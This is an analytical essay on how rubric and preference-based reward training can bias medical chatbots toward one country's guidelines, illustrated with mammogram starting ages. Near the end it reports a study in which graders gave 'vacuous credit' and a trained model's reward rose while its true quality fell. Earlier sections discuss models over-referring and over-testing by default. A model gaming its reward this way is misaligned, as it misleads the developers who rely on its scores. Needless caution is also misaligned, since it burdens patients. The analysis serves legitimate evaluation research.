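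Those thresholds also varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. All 18 configurations leaned towards safety by default, some much more than others. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. But small models without reasoning barely responded to such instructions, and Anthropic's Claude models shifted their thresholds less than the researchers asked. The researchers also couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly, and its threshold didn't explain all of its missed emergencies.

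People who are referred for care don't always go. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier tools, includes a study in which 53% of patients rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within two days. If models tell too many people to go to hospital, users may ignore the advice even when it is right.

Models also tend to recommend more tests than doctors do. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aran and colleagues in which language models suggested broader testing and more referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost. In the Bergamaschi study, nine doctors wrote plans for 200 cases and revised them after seeing a model's advice. The share of plans that fully followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because the doctors added tests, treatments and referrals. They added something inappropriate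 in only 4% of cases, so much of the extra care followed guidelines.

Rubrics can encourage this habit. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for each of four useful tests. A doctor who orders two now, and plans to order the others only if the results are abnormal, scores 0.5. A model that lists 15 tests scores 1.0 if the four are among them, and it loses no points for the other 11. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring may reward checklists.

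Doctors have a similar problem with defensive medicine, the practice of ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. In *National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (2010), Mello and colleagues estimated its cost in the United States at about $46 billion a year, in 2008 dollars. The figure is rough because a doctor can order a scan both out of fear of a lawsuit and for a good medical reason. A reward that minimised the developer's liability could spread this habit to countries where patients pay for their own scans and rarely sue.

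### What a cautious criterion must specify

A grader can't reliably mark a criterion such as "gives the most conservative advice", because it has to guess which of the five rules the writer meant. The writer needs to name the harm, the person who would suffer it, and the alternative.

| Criterion | Which harm | To whom | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeking rabies treatment today if the bite may have happened where dogs carry rabies | Death from rabies | The person bitten | A few needless injections |
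| Says that paracetamol is suitable for a fever in pregnancy | Effects of an untreated fever | Mother and baby | A link with autism that the best studies don't support |
| Sends anyone with a sudden, severe headache and a weak arm to emergency care | Death or brain damage | The person with the headache | The cost of a needless visit |

The comparison shows when caution has small enough downsides to serve as a default and when it can't settle the question. For the 43-year-old, a writer who names death from breast cancer as the harm and compares it with extra false alarms will probably reward starting screening now. A writer who instead names surgery for a harmless cancer and compares it with a small reduction in deaths may reward waiting until 50. Both criteria are precise and cautious, but they favour different countries' guidelines.

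Points can express how bad one mistake is compared with another, but training may not preserve the ratio. Suppose a rubric deducts 10 points for missing an emergency and 2 for a needless referral. A model that maximised its expected score would refer anyone with more than a 17% chance of an emergency. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each question. If the answers to each question differ only in whether they refer the patient, this division gives both mistakes equal weight, and the model learns to refer only when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. A developer can restore the intended threshold by training on each emergency five times as often, or by leaving out the division.

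## The guideline most of the graders use at home

If a developer doesn't choose a default guideline, the makeup of the physician pool will often determine one. Doctors tend to write and mark criteria according to the guidelines they work under, so if most of them work in one country, its guideline can easily become the default without anyone choosing it. A developer could also adopt this default on purpose by counting the home guidelines in the pool and treating the most common one as correct.

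The most common guideline among the graders can differ from the one used by the largest national group. Suppose Americans are the largest group, at 30% of the doctors, and the other 70% come from five countries where breast screening starts at 50. Then 50 is the most common answer. This can happen even when most of the doctors come from one country, if they follow different guidelines, as American doctors do on mammograms. If 25% of a pool follows the USPSTF, 20% the American College of Physicians and 15% the American College of Radiology, while the other 40% works in England, the English guideline is the most common even though 60% of the pool is American.

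### Who writes the criteria

One person can write a criterion about the age for a first mammogram without anyone else's agreement. In the earlier example, a physician in Chicago wrote 40, and one in Leeds would have written 50. If 60% of rubric authors work in the United States, the rest work in England, and developers assign questions at random, about 60% of the rubrics on this topic will reward the American answer.

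The model isn't told who wrote a rubric, so when a question contains no clue to the country, the American answer earns the points 60% of the time and the English answer 40%. Always giving the American answer scores highest, although 40% of the rubric writers would mark it wrong. A model that matched the pool's split by giving the American answer 60% of the time would earn the points in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

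Sometimes several doctors write criteria for the same conversation. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan, they found a rubric that gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, because nobody had reconciled the doctors' criteria. An answer that recommends stopping the drug therefore loses 3 points overall. The contradiction may have had nothing to do with the doctors' countries, but if their home guidelines conflicted, the larger point value could decide the score in the same way.

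Authors can also write rubrics for countries other than their own. The HealthBench rubric that required Brazilian emergency numbers was for a user who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, so its author had adapted it to the user's likely country. Nothing in a plain English question about mammograms would remind an author to do this.

### How a 60% majority wins every time

Several doctors may grade the same answer, and the simplest way for developers to combine their grades is to average them. Suppose 60% of the graders work in country A, and every grader passes an answer only if it follows their home guideline. An answer that follows country A's guideline earns 0.6, and an answer that follows a different guideline earns at most 0.4.

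Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, this lead affects training as strongly as if all the graders had agreed. This would be true even if the graders were split 51 to 49, provided that the answers differed in no other way.

Developers could instead draw graders at random from the pool for each answer and take a majority vote. With three graders, A's guideline wins if at least two of them work in A, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

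| Graders per answer | Votes that A's guideline wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

A larger panel is usually more reliable, but here it only makes A's answer more certain to win. Smaller panels don't help the minority either, because the model still gets more reward by giving A's answer to every question than by guessing which questions had a panel from elsewhere.

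Panels are often too small to guarantee a majority. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases in HealthBench's grading data had exactly two graders. In a 60/40 pool, both graders would come from A 36% of the time, neither would 16% of the time, and the pair would be split the other 48% of the time. If a third doctor from the same pool settles each tie, A's guideline wins 65% of the time, just as with panels of three. If a senior reviewer from A settles every tie, it wins 84% of the time.

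The averages change if doctors accept more than one guideline. Suppose 60% of the graders are American and the other 40% follow the European guideline, passing only a starting age of 45. If half the American graders would pass 45 as well as 40, the European answer averages 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the American answer. Asking graders "Would you accept this advice from a colleague abroad?" instead of "Is this correct?" could therefore change the default, even with the same doctors.

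### When doctors compare answers

Instead of writing criteria, some developers show doctors two answers at a time, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model receives the answers but not the doctor's country. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything like this that affects people's ratings but isn't given to the reward model.

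They proved that the standard training method then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a grader prefers it to another candidate answer:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here *n* is the number of candidate answers and *p(a, b)* is the share of graders who prefer *a* to *b*. The proof relies on the training method, which gives each answer a score and predicts from the gap between two scores how often graders will prefer one answer to the other. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

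The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but a 60% majority can lose when there are three. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows this with five people choosing a favourite colour, and the same example applies to mammograms.

| Doctors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Americans | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Two who follow the European guideline | 45 | 50 | 40 |

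An answer gets one point each time a doctor prefers it to one of the others. Starting at 45, the European answer, wins with 7 points, against 6 for 40 and 2 for 50, even though three of the five doctors put 40 first. Without 50 as an option, 40 would have beaten 45 by three votes to two. The default can therefore depend on which answers the developers happened to compare, as well as on who compared them.

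The result can also depend on whether the doctors report their preferences honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting them. If the three Americans pretended to like 45 least, 40 would get 6 points, 50 would get 5 and 45 would get 4.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the theorem's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. They stress that the theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use one set of parameters for every question, and they can fail in ways that Borda count doesn't. In some constructed cases, such a model ranks an answer above one that every grader prefers.

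Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. In the mammogram example, age 40 beats each of the other two ages by three to two, so the American answer would win after all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that Borda-like training can fail to choose an answer that would beat every rival head to head.

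Comparisons also don't record how strongly each grader prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. In the same way, a mostly British pool might slightly prefer an answer about dog bites that leaves out rabies, and that omission could be fatal for a user in Delhi.

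The theorem doesn't apply to a score that a program adds up from marked criteria. It becomes relevant to rubric rewards if developers combine them with a reward model trained on comparisons, or train the automated grader on comparisons.

### What the automated grader learns

A criterion such as "says that screening starts at 40" leaves an automated grader little to decide. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models*, clinicians wrote criteria with one claim each, and three language models marked 552 results. Each model agreed with the clinician's mark on 92.8% to 94.6% of the results. When criteria are this specific, the person who writes them mostly determines the default guideline.

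If the criterion is vague, an off-the-shelf grader falls back on its own default, which may well be American.

Developers can also train the grader on doctors' marks. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on 52,209 marks. Its agreement with two groups of doctors in China rose from 0.78 and 0.77 to 0.84 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This improves a Chinese test, but the same method would teach a grader A's guideline if most of the marks came from A.

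Developers usually check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with the physicians, but that won't reveal this problem. In the 60/40 pool, a grader that had learned only A's guideline would agree with 60% of individual marks on location-sensitive questions. If developers first settled each mark by a majority vote of 101 doctors, its agreement would rise to 98%.

Automated graders can also treat the examples in a criterion as requirements. In their earlier study of HealthBench in Japan, Hisada and colleagues describe a user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who asked what to eat. The model suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The grader failed the answer on a criterion about protein, objecting that it didn't recommend eating more protein and didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

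### An Indian chatbot and an American law

Dey and colleagues' test of Myna Bolo, the chatbot for women in Mumbai, shows how such criteria can affect a local service. They used a language model to find 637 HealthBench conversations about sexual and reproductive health, had two people check the selection, and tested the chatbot on the 330 that contained a single question. It couldn't answer 86 of them, mainly because they mentioned places outside its knowledge base or needed specialist knowledge.

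One question was whether breastfeeding in public is legal. Myna Bolo replied that no Indian law forbids it, that people generally accept it, and that a shawl can give some privacy. It lost the points because the criterion required an answer to mention American laws protecting breastfeeding and to explain that the law varies between countries. Requiring the explanation is sensible when the user's country is unknown. But requiring American laws creates an American default, because an answer that explained the variation using Indian and British law would still fail.

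The criteria about safe fish and the price of a contraceptive coil had the same problem. The example about the cost of IVF is less convincing, because its criterion required prices in the United States, Britain, Europe, Asia and Africa, which is reasonable when the user could live anywhere. Myna Bolo gave Indian prices because it serves women in Mumbai. Part of its low score therefore came from testing a service with a known location on questions that didn't specify one.

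Other low scores had nothing to do with countries. One user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" and Myna Bolo answered as if 48 meant hours, but the criterion was written for a 48-year-old. When a user's period was two weeks late, the chatbot suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", but the criterion required it to recommend one explicitly if she was sexually active. Many criteria also required long explanations, but the chatbot gives short answers for women who may not read well.

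Dey and colleagues show that some criteria contain American assumptions, but they don't show who wrote those criteria. An Indian physician who expected mostly American users could have written the criterion about breastfeeding law. To attribute the assumptions to the make-up of the pool, researchers would need to compare criteria that doctors from different countries wrote for the same questions.

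### How often HealthBench's physicians disagree

The largest study of disagreement among HealthBench's graders doesn't make that comparison either. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks that 186 of the physicians gave to 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the marks came from each source.

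| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician marked the answer | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they used | 15.8% |
| Everything else, including the details of the case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are more lenient than others overall, so it doesn't show that a grader's country hardly matters. Suppose a doctor from Chicago and one from Leeds grade the same 100 answers, half of which say 40 and half 50. The Chicago doctor passes only the answers that say 40, and the Leeds doctor passes only those that say 50. They disagree about all 100 answers, but each passes exactly half, so the physician's share of the variation would be zero. The effect of their home guidelines would be part of the 81.8%.

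Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test the effect of the graders' country. Their 34 criteria were ones that several physicians had agreed on, and this selection may have excluded many that depend on a national guideline. The study therefore can't establish whether home guidelines affect HealthBench's marks.

It does show that missing information matters. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

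| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Stating the user's country could therefore reduce disagreement on location-sensitive questions, since a missing country is one kind of missing context. But the labels don't separate a missing country from a missing age or drug list, and the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

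### A pool from one country on purpose

For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues deliberately recruited physicians from only one country, China. They gave the 141 physicians 73 general criteria as a reference, one of which ranks guidelines by preference. Chinese guidelines come first, then East Asian and pan-Asian ones, then those mainly for European, American and Asian populations. Guidelines for all populations, which would presumably include the WHO's, come last. An answer that uses a source lower in the order should explain why and state its limits.

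Under another reference criterion, models should not recommend drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. The whole reference list wasn't applied to every case, so the order of preference may not affect every score.

The skew is greater than in the 60/40 pool, since the Chinese answer can earn the full score. But *ClinConsensus* states its default openly and is designed to test Chinese practice. Zheng and colleagues also warn that it needs to be validated again before use in another health system. A developer who used it to train a chatbot for users everywhere would make Chinese practice an unstated default.

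Doctors in the same country don't always agree. When two groups of physicians in China marked the same answers, their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model wrote the answers. Developers therefore shouldn't attribute all disagreement in an international pool to home guidelines, because some of it is ordinary variation between doctors.

### Why trust the majority

The best argument for using the graders' most common home guideline is that the graders are practising doctors. They answer for their mistakes and can judge cases that no guideline covers. If the developer keeps good records, an outsider can also audit the process by counting the graders and checking the marks.

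A majority vote is particularly useful when the question has one right answer. If each of 101 doctors independently has a 60% chance of being right about whether a drug causes a side effect, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and the calculation is the same as for the panel of 101 graders. But when 60% of doctors follow A's guideline because they live in A, the 98% is only the chance that the vote identifies the largest group.

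A guideline may be the most common one among graders for reasons unrelated to medicine. A company might recruit doctors who write good English, respond to its advertisements and accept its rates of pay. If it later hires 50 more doctors in Manila, the default could change without any new evidence or any change in who uses the product.

The majority's guideline could still be a good default if the graders resembled the users whose country is unknown. Even then, a vote would give a small loss in A the same weight as a large loss elsewhere. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and argues that pooling can hide cases where several answers are valid. Both 40 and 50 are valid starting ages in the countries that recommend them, so the doctors who chose the less common age are not mistaken.

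On balance, the graders' majority view deserves trust except on questions that depend on the country, where it deserves little. A developer could therefore keep ordinary voting for most criteria and treat location-sensitive ones separately.

### Correcting an unbalanced pool

The first step is to publish how many of the participating doctors work in each country. A list of countries isn't enough. OpenAI's figure of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries would be accurate even if 203 of them had worked in one country and one in each of the other 59. The count should separate rubric authors, graders and those who settle disagreements, because a balanced group of graders can't correct a criterion that already specifies 40. It should also be broken down by topic, since a pool can be balanced overall while Americans write every rubric on screening.

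Developers can also weight the marks by where the users live. Each grader's weight is their country's share of the users divided by its share of the graders. Suppose a pool has 100 graders from three countries with conflicting guidelines.

| Country | Share of graders | Share of users | Weight per grader | Share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% |
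| C | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50% |

C's answer now earns 0.5 instead of 0.1 and becomes the default. This is fairer than letting recruitment determine the default, but half the users still live in a country whose guideline loses every time. The result also depends heavily on ten doctors. By a standard statistical formula, the weighted marks are only about as precise as those of 35 equally weighted graders. Weighting also can't help a country with no graders.

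Weighting changes how much each grader's vote counts but not the voting rule. If the developer also wants to account for how much harm each wrong answer would do, they need the expected-loss calculation, and they can use the doctors' judgements to help estimate the losses.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group, one of several approaches that Halpern and colleagues survey. Doctors in Chicago would then no longer outvote doctors in Leeds, and the developer could use the British reward for users known to be in Britain. For users whose country is unknown, the developer would still have to choose one of the rewards or combine them.

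Developers have to find the criteria that depend on the country before they can correct them. When only two graders disagree, the reason could be national or personal. Three doctors from each of two countries make a national pattern easier to see. If the doctors marked by coin toss, all three from one country would pass an answer and all three from the other would fail it only about 3% of the time, so a split like that is a good reason to check the two countries' guidelines.

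Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need the graders' countries. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the ratings. They tested one version on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained it on each type of rating separately, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they mixed the two types without labels, the figure fell to 53%. They didn't test differences between countries, but a similar drop on screening questions would be a useful warning.

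The most useful remedy is to label each criterion with its jurisdiction, source and date, such as "United States, USPSTF, 2024". The criteria in *A rubric-based controlled comparison* already have a field for the guideline they rely on, and Dey and colleagues want checks that account for region and date. For Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues had physicians declare any conflicts of interest involving organisations that write guidelines, and excluded those with a direct conflict from the final decision on a disputed criterion. Developers could go further and prevent a doctor from casting the deciding vote for their own country's guideline.

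Labelling thousands of criteria would take time, but language models could draft the labels for doctors to check. In Hisada and colleagues' adaptation for Japan, specialists accepted a language model's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Later reviewers found foreign assumptions in five of 1,020 criteria. In all five, a Japanese term made the criterion look local. For example, the model had named a Japanese institution that didn't offer the service. Doctors checking the labels should therefore compare the advice with the cited guideline and not rely on the name alone.

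With labels, a program can apply a criterion only when the user lives in its jurisdiction. If the program left "says that screening starts at 40" out of the Chicago physician's rubric, the American and English answers would both score 4/4 = 1.0, and training would no longer favour either age. But an answer that gave no age could also earn full marks by mentioning false alarms, so the rubric would need another criterion to reward telling the woman when screening might start.

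## Rewarding answers that present several guidelines

The missing criterion could reward an answer that gives the woman the main recommended starting ages, explains why they differ and tells her how to find out which applies to her. Other answers that don't commit to one guideline can look similar.

| Answer | What it might tell the 43-year-old | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Guidelines vary, so talk to your doctor." | Any age she could use |
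| Bare list | "40 in the US, 45 under the European guideline, 50 in England." | The reason, and how to choose |
| Conditional on country | "If you live in the US, start now. If you live in England, wait for your invitation." | The reason |
| Several guidelines | "The main US panel recommends starting at 40, while England invites women from 50. They weigh the deaths prevented against the false alarms differently. Your country's screening programme can tell you which age it uses." | A single instruction |

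When guidelines differ because of a local fact, it is often enough for an answer to say how the advice depends on the country. A man with a dog bite needs to know whether dogs in the area carry rabies, but he doesn't need to know how guideline panels reason.

The reason behind a guideline matters more for mammograms, because knowing the user's country doesn't settle the age to start. The Los Angeles Times' *When should you get a mammogram?* (2026) compares the American recommendations. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly mammograms from 45 to 54 but says women can choose to start at 40. Its screening expert explains that breast cancer is more common at 45 to 49 than in the early forties, and closer to the rate at 50 to 54. A woman in Chicago who reads only "if you live in the US, start now" wouldn't learn that the American Cancer Society would let her wait until 45.

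### The range of reasonable answers

Research on pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems can reflect people's differing values and views, includes a similar proposal for all kinds of questions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralism. In Overton pluralism, named after the political term "Overton window" for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, a model presents every reasonable answer. In steerable pluralism, it adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as NHS guidance for a user in Leeds. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

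Distributional pluralism would work badly for the mammogram question. If 60% of doctors recommended starting at 40 and the rest at 50, the model would tell 60% of women to start at 40 and the others to wait until 50, so the advice each woman got would depend on chance.

For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority would agree with. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. The Overton window for a question *x* is then

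$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

and a response should cover everything in the window and nothing outside it. Suppose the window for the woman's question contains 40, 45 and 50, and an answer offers her 40, 50 and 25. It covers two of the three reasonable ages, and two of its own three ages are reasonable. A reward needs to measure both, since a model could otherwise cover the window by listing every age from 25 to 75.

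Popularity is a poor test of what is reasonable in medicine, as herbal remedies illustrate. A rubric writer could instead require that a responsible health body currently makes the recommendation and can defend it with evidence.

There is little evidence on how well models do this across countries. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works, 29 of which met its stricter criteria for comparison. Four of the 29 tested Overton pluralism, and none of those four made comparisons by country. Training models for Overton pluralism seems feasible, though. An earlier method needed several models to supply the perspectives and another to merge them, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover them directly.

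Rewarding cautious wording won't make a model present several guidelines. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more political viewpoints tended to score lower on neutrality.

### A rubric for the mammogram question

The rubric below uses HealthBench's formula with illustrative points. It scores the vague answer and the several-guideline answer from the first table, along with a long list. The long list contains only five correctly stated recommendations and the false claim that the WHO recommends yearly mammograms from age 35.

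| Criterion | Points | Several guidelines | Vague | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that recommended starting ages differ | +1 | Met | Met | Met |
| Gives one current starting age and its source | +2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Gives a different current starting age and its source | +2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Explains that panels weigh deaths prevented against harms differently | +2 | Met | Not met | Not met |
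| Gives a specific next step, such as checking her national screening programme | +3 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Lists more than four recommendations | −2 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Attributes to a body a recommendation it doesn't make | −5 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1/10 = 0.1 | −2/10 = −0.2 |

Saying that ages differ earns only 1 point because it requires no knowledge of any guideline. "Talk to your doctor" earns nothing as a next step because it leaves out what she should ask. The long list would score 0.3 without the false claim about the WHO.

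The grader also needs a dated list of current recommendations. The Society of Behavioral Medicine distinguishes conflict between current sources from "asynchronous conflict", in which an old version of a guideline contradicts a new one. For example, it would be wrong for an answer to present the USPSTF's old starting age of 50 and its current starting age of 40 as competing recommendations, because the second replaced the first.

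Naming the source also prevents graders from rejecting an answer that a current guideline supports. In HealthDay's *Confusion Continues Over Age To Start Breast Cancer Screening, Survey Finds* (2026), 44% of 1,043 American women thought mammograms should start at 50. The article called this incorrect, although the American College of Physicians had recommended routine mammograms from 50 two weeks earlier. An answer should earn points for "the American College of Physicians recommends routine screening from 50" but lose them for misattributing that advice, as in "The USPSTF says 50."

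The rubric accepts any two ages from current guidelines, so it doesn't favour one country's guideline. But models already lean towards American sources, and a woman in Nairobi could easily get an American age and an English one. The rubric gives the most points for the next step because that is the most useful part of the answer for her.

### When training favours this answer

If graders are split 60/40 between the American and English ages, an answer that gives only one guideline earns at most 0.6. An answer that gives several guidelines earns 1 − *d* if every grader accepts it but deducts *d* for its length or lost clarity. It scores higher than the best single-guideline answer when *d* is below 0.4.

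More generally, if *m* is the share of graders who accept the most popular single-guideline answer and *s* is the share who accept the several-guideline answer, the latter wins when

$$s - d > m$$

If a fifth of the graders reject any answer that mentions a foreign guideline, the largest penalty the longer answer can take without losing its advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If 90% of the graders share one guideline and everyone accepts the longer answer, the limit is 0.1. Training therefore favours answers with several guidelines least when nearly all graders share one guideline, which is when users elsewhere most need them.

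*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind. Among other checks, it multiplies the rubric score by (1 + *Q*)/2, where *Q* is the lowest of an answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision, each between 0 and 1. If the single-guideline answer has a *Q* of 1, the several-guideline answer wins in the 60/40 pool if its own *Q* is above 0.2, and in a 90/10 pool if it is above 0.8.

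Under GRPO, the model also has to produce an answer that presents several guidelines before training can reinforce it. Suppose that, in a group of eight answers, three give the American age and earn 0.6, three give the English age and earn 0.4, and two present both and earn 0.9. The answers that present both get a push of +1.45, the American ones 0 and the English ones −0.97. But if no answer presents both, the model drifts towards the majority's guideline as before. Developers can avoid this by first training the model on examples of answers that do. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting several reasonable answers to a question and training a model to synthesize them.

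A mixed pool of graders can also reward vague answers. "Guidelines vary, so talk to your doctor" doesn't contradict any grader's home guideline, so graders who look only for errors would all pass it. It is also short, so it would avoid most of the length penalty. Graders need criteria that require an answer to give specific ages and a next step.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Even with those criteria, an automated grader may give points for stock phrases. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, meaning a high score on a criterion when the answer leaves out what the criterion requires. In their example, a patient with a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the grader marks this criterion as met when the model only notes that guidelines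 differ between regions and gives no schedule.

An experiment measured the problem using 1,000 answers that graders had marked as correct during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion from each answer and kept the generic statements. Two graders then marked the edited answers and a comparison set from which GPT-5.5 had removed the generic statements instead.

| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
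|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The graders identified some of the missing content but still gave most of the credit. On the mammogram rubric, a lenient grader could count "guidelines vary" as an explanation and "talk to your doctor" as a specific next step, which would raise the vague answer's score from 0.1 to 0.6. When Fan and Yoon trained a small model on HealthBench with these graders, its training reward rose while its scores from three stronger graders fell.

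To fix this, they score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and count only the lowest of the three scores. They also revise loose wording during training, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". On the hard portion of HealthBench, the full method improved the accuracy of three small models by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO. They trained each model only once per method, so chance may explain some of the gain.

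Fan and Yoon also pair each training question with a copy that changes one fact, such as the patient's age. A developer could pair the woman's question with a copy in which she lives in Leeds. The rubric for that copy would reward only the age given in the English guideline, so a model that had learned to recite "guidelines differ" would lose points.

### Criteria that demand too much

Criteria that require specific content can be too narrow. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used language models to look for faults in 1,135 HealthBench Professional criteria. One category, "misaligned or rigid", covers criteria that grade the wrong thing, contain a wrong assumption or make needlessly strict demands. GPT-5.4 put 65.4% of the criteria in this category, and a majority of five models did so for 55.9%. These figures are rough because the models often disagreed about which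 criteria were faulty, and no doctors labelled the criteria.

This is compatible with Kaul and Khurshid's finding that guidelines support most of the same benchmark, because a criterion can match a guideline and still be too strict. For example, the NHS leaflet says women get their first invitation between 50 and 53, while LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that invitations start at 50. A criterion that required "50 to 53" would fail an answer that said "from 50", although a 43-year-old would make the same plans with either.

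Dixit and Hosseini also tested criteria that bundle several requirements. They split each one into parts of equal value and regraded the same answers with the same grader. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations, because an answer that met one option no longer earned full credit. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a criterion's author may have meant any one option to be enough, so a lower score after splitting isn't necessarily a better one.

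The mammogram rubric has separate criteria for the first and second ages, so an answer with only one earns partial credit. Splitting the criteria by country would be a mistake here. If the American, European, English and WHO ages each earned 2 points, an answer would have to list all four for full marks, and the rubric is supposed to discourage such long lists.

### When one guideline is discredited

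Presenting two positions side by side implies that they have similar support. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly defined Overton window can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. They also note that language models have difficulty expressing certainty accurately, so a rubric writer should put the level of support in the criterion instead of leaving the model to estimate it.

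A position isn't reasonable just because it comes from an official source. In the earlier example of a pregnant woman with a fever, an answer could give equal space to the FDA's warning about paracetamol and the British regulator's advice that she can take it. The answer would describe both accurately but still mislead her, because the best studies don't support the warning. The split over US vaccine advice creates a similar risk.

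A rubric writer can decide whether an answer should present both positions by looking at what the two sides disagree about. If they disagree about a fact that good studies have largely settled, the answer should state the fact and mention the other position only if the user has probably heard it. If they accept the same studies but weigh the results differently, the answer should present both positions.

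The mammogram dispute is mostly of the latter kind, although HealthDay reported that American radiologists accused the College of Physicians of using "outdated and hyperbolic information". Physician's Weekly's *UK Age Trial* describes how experts read one large British trial, which compared women who had yearly mammograms from about age 40 until 48 with women who had their first at about 50. Deaths from breast cancer were 25% lower in the early group over the first ten years, with no further reduction after that. In the early group, 18.1% of women had at least one false alarm.

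Trial leader Stephen Duffy and his colleagues concluded that lowering the starting age to 40 could save lives. Anthony Miller, who had led a Canadian screening trial, agreed that the study was well conducted but thought it left the question open because it had no group that was never offered screening. Neither position is fringe, and *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women* traces the dispute among experts back to at least 1993.

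### How people respond to conflicting advice

Even an accurate account of a real disagreement may upset or confuse readers. *Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography* reports a 2016 experiment with 1,474 American women aged 35 to 55. The researchers randomly assigned each woman a news story with no, low, medium or high conflict about mammograms. More conflict led to more negative emotions, confusion, backlash against cancer recommendations and mixed feelings about screening, although the mixed feelings levelled off when conflict was high. Poorer women did not respond very differently from richer ones.

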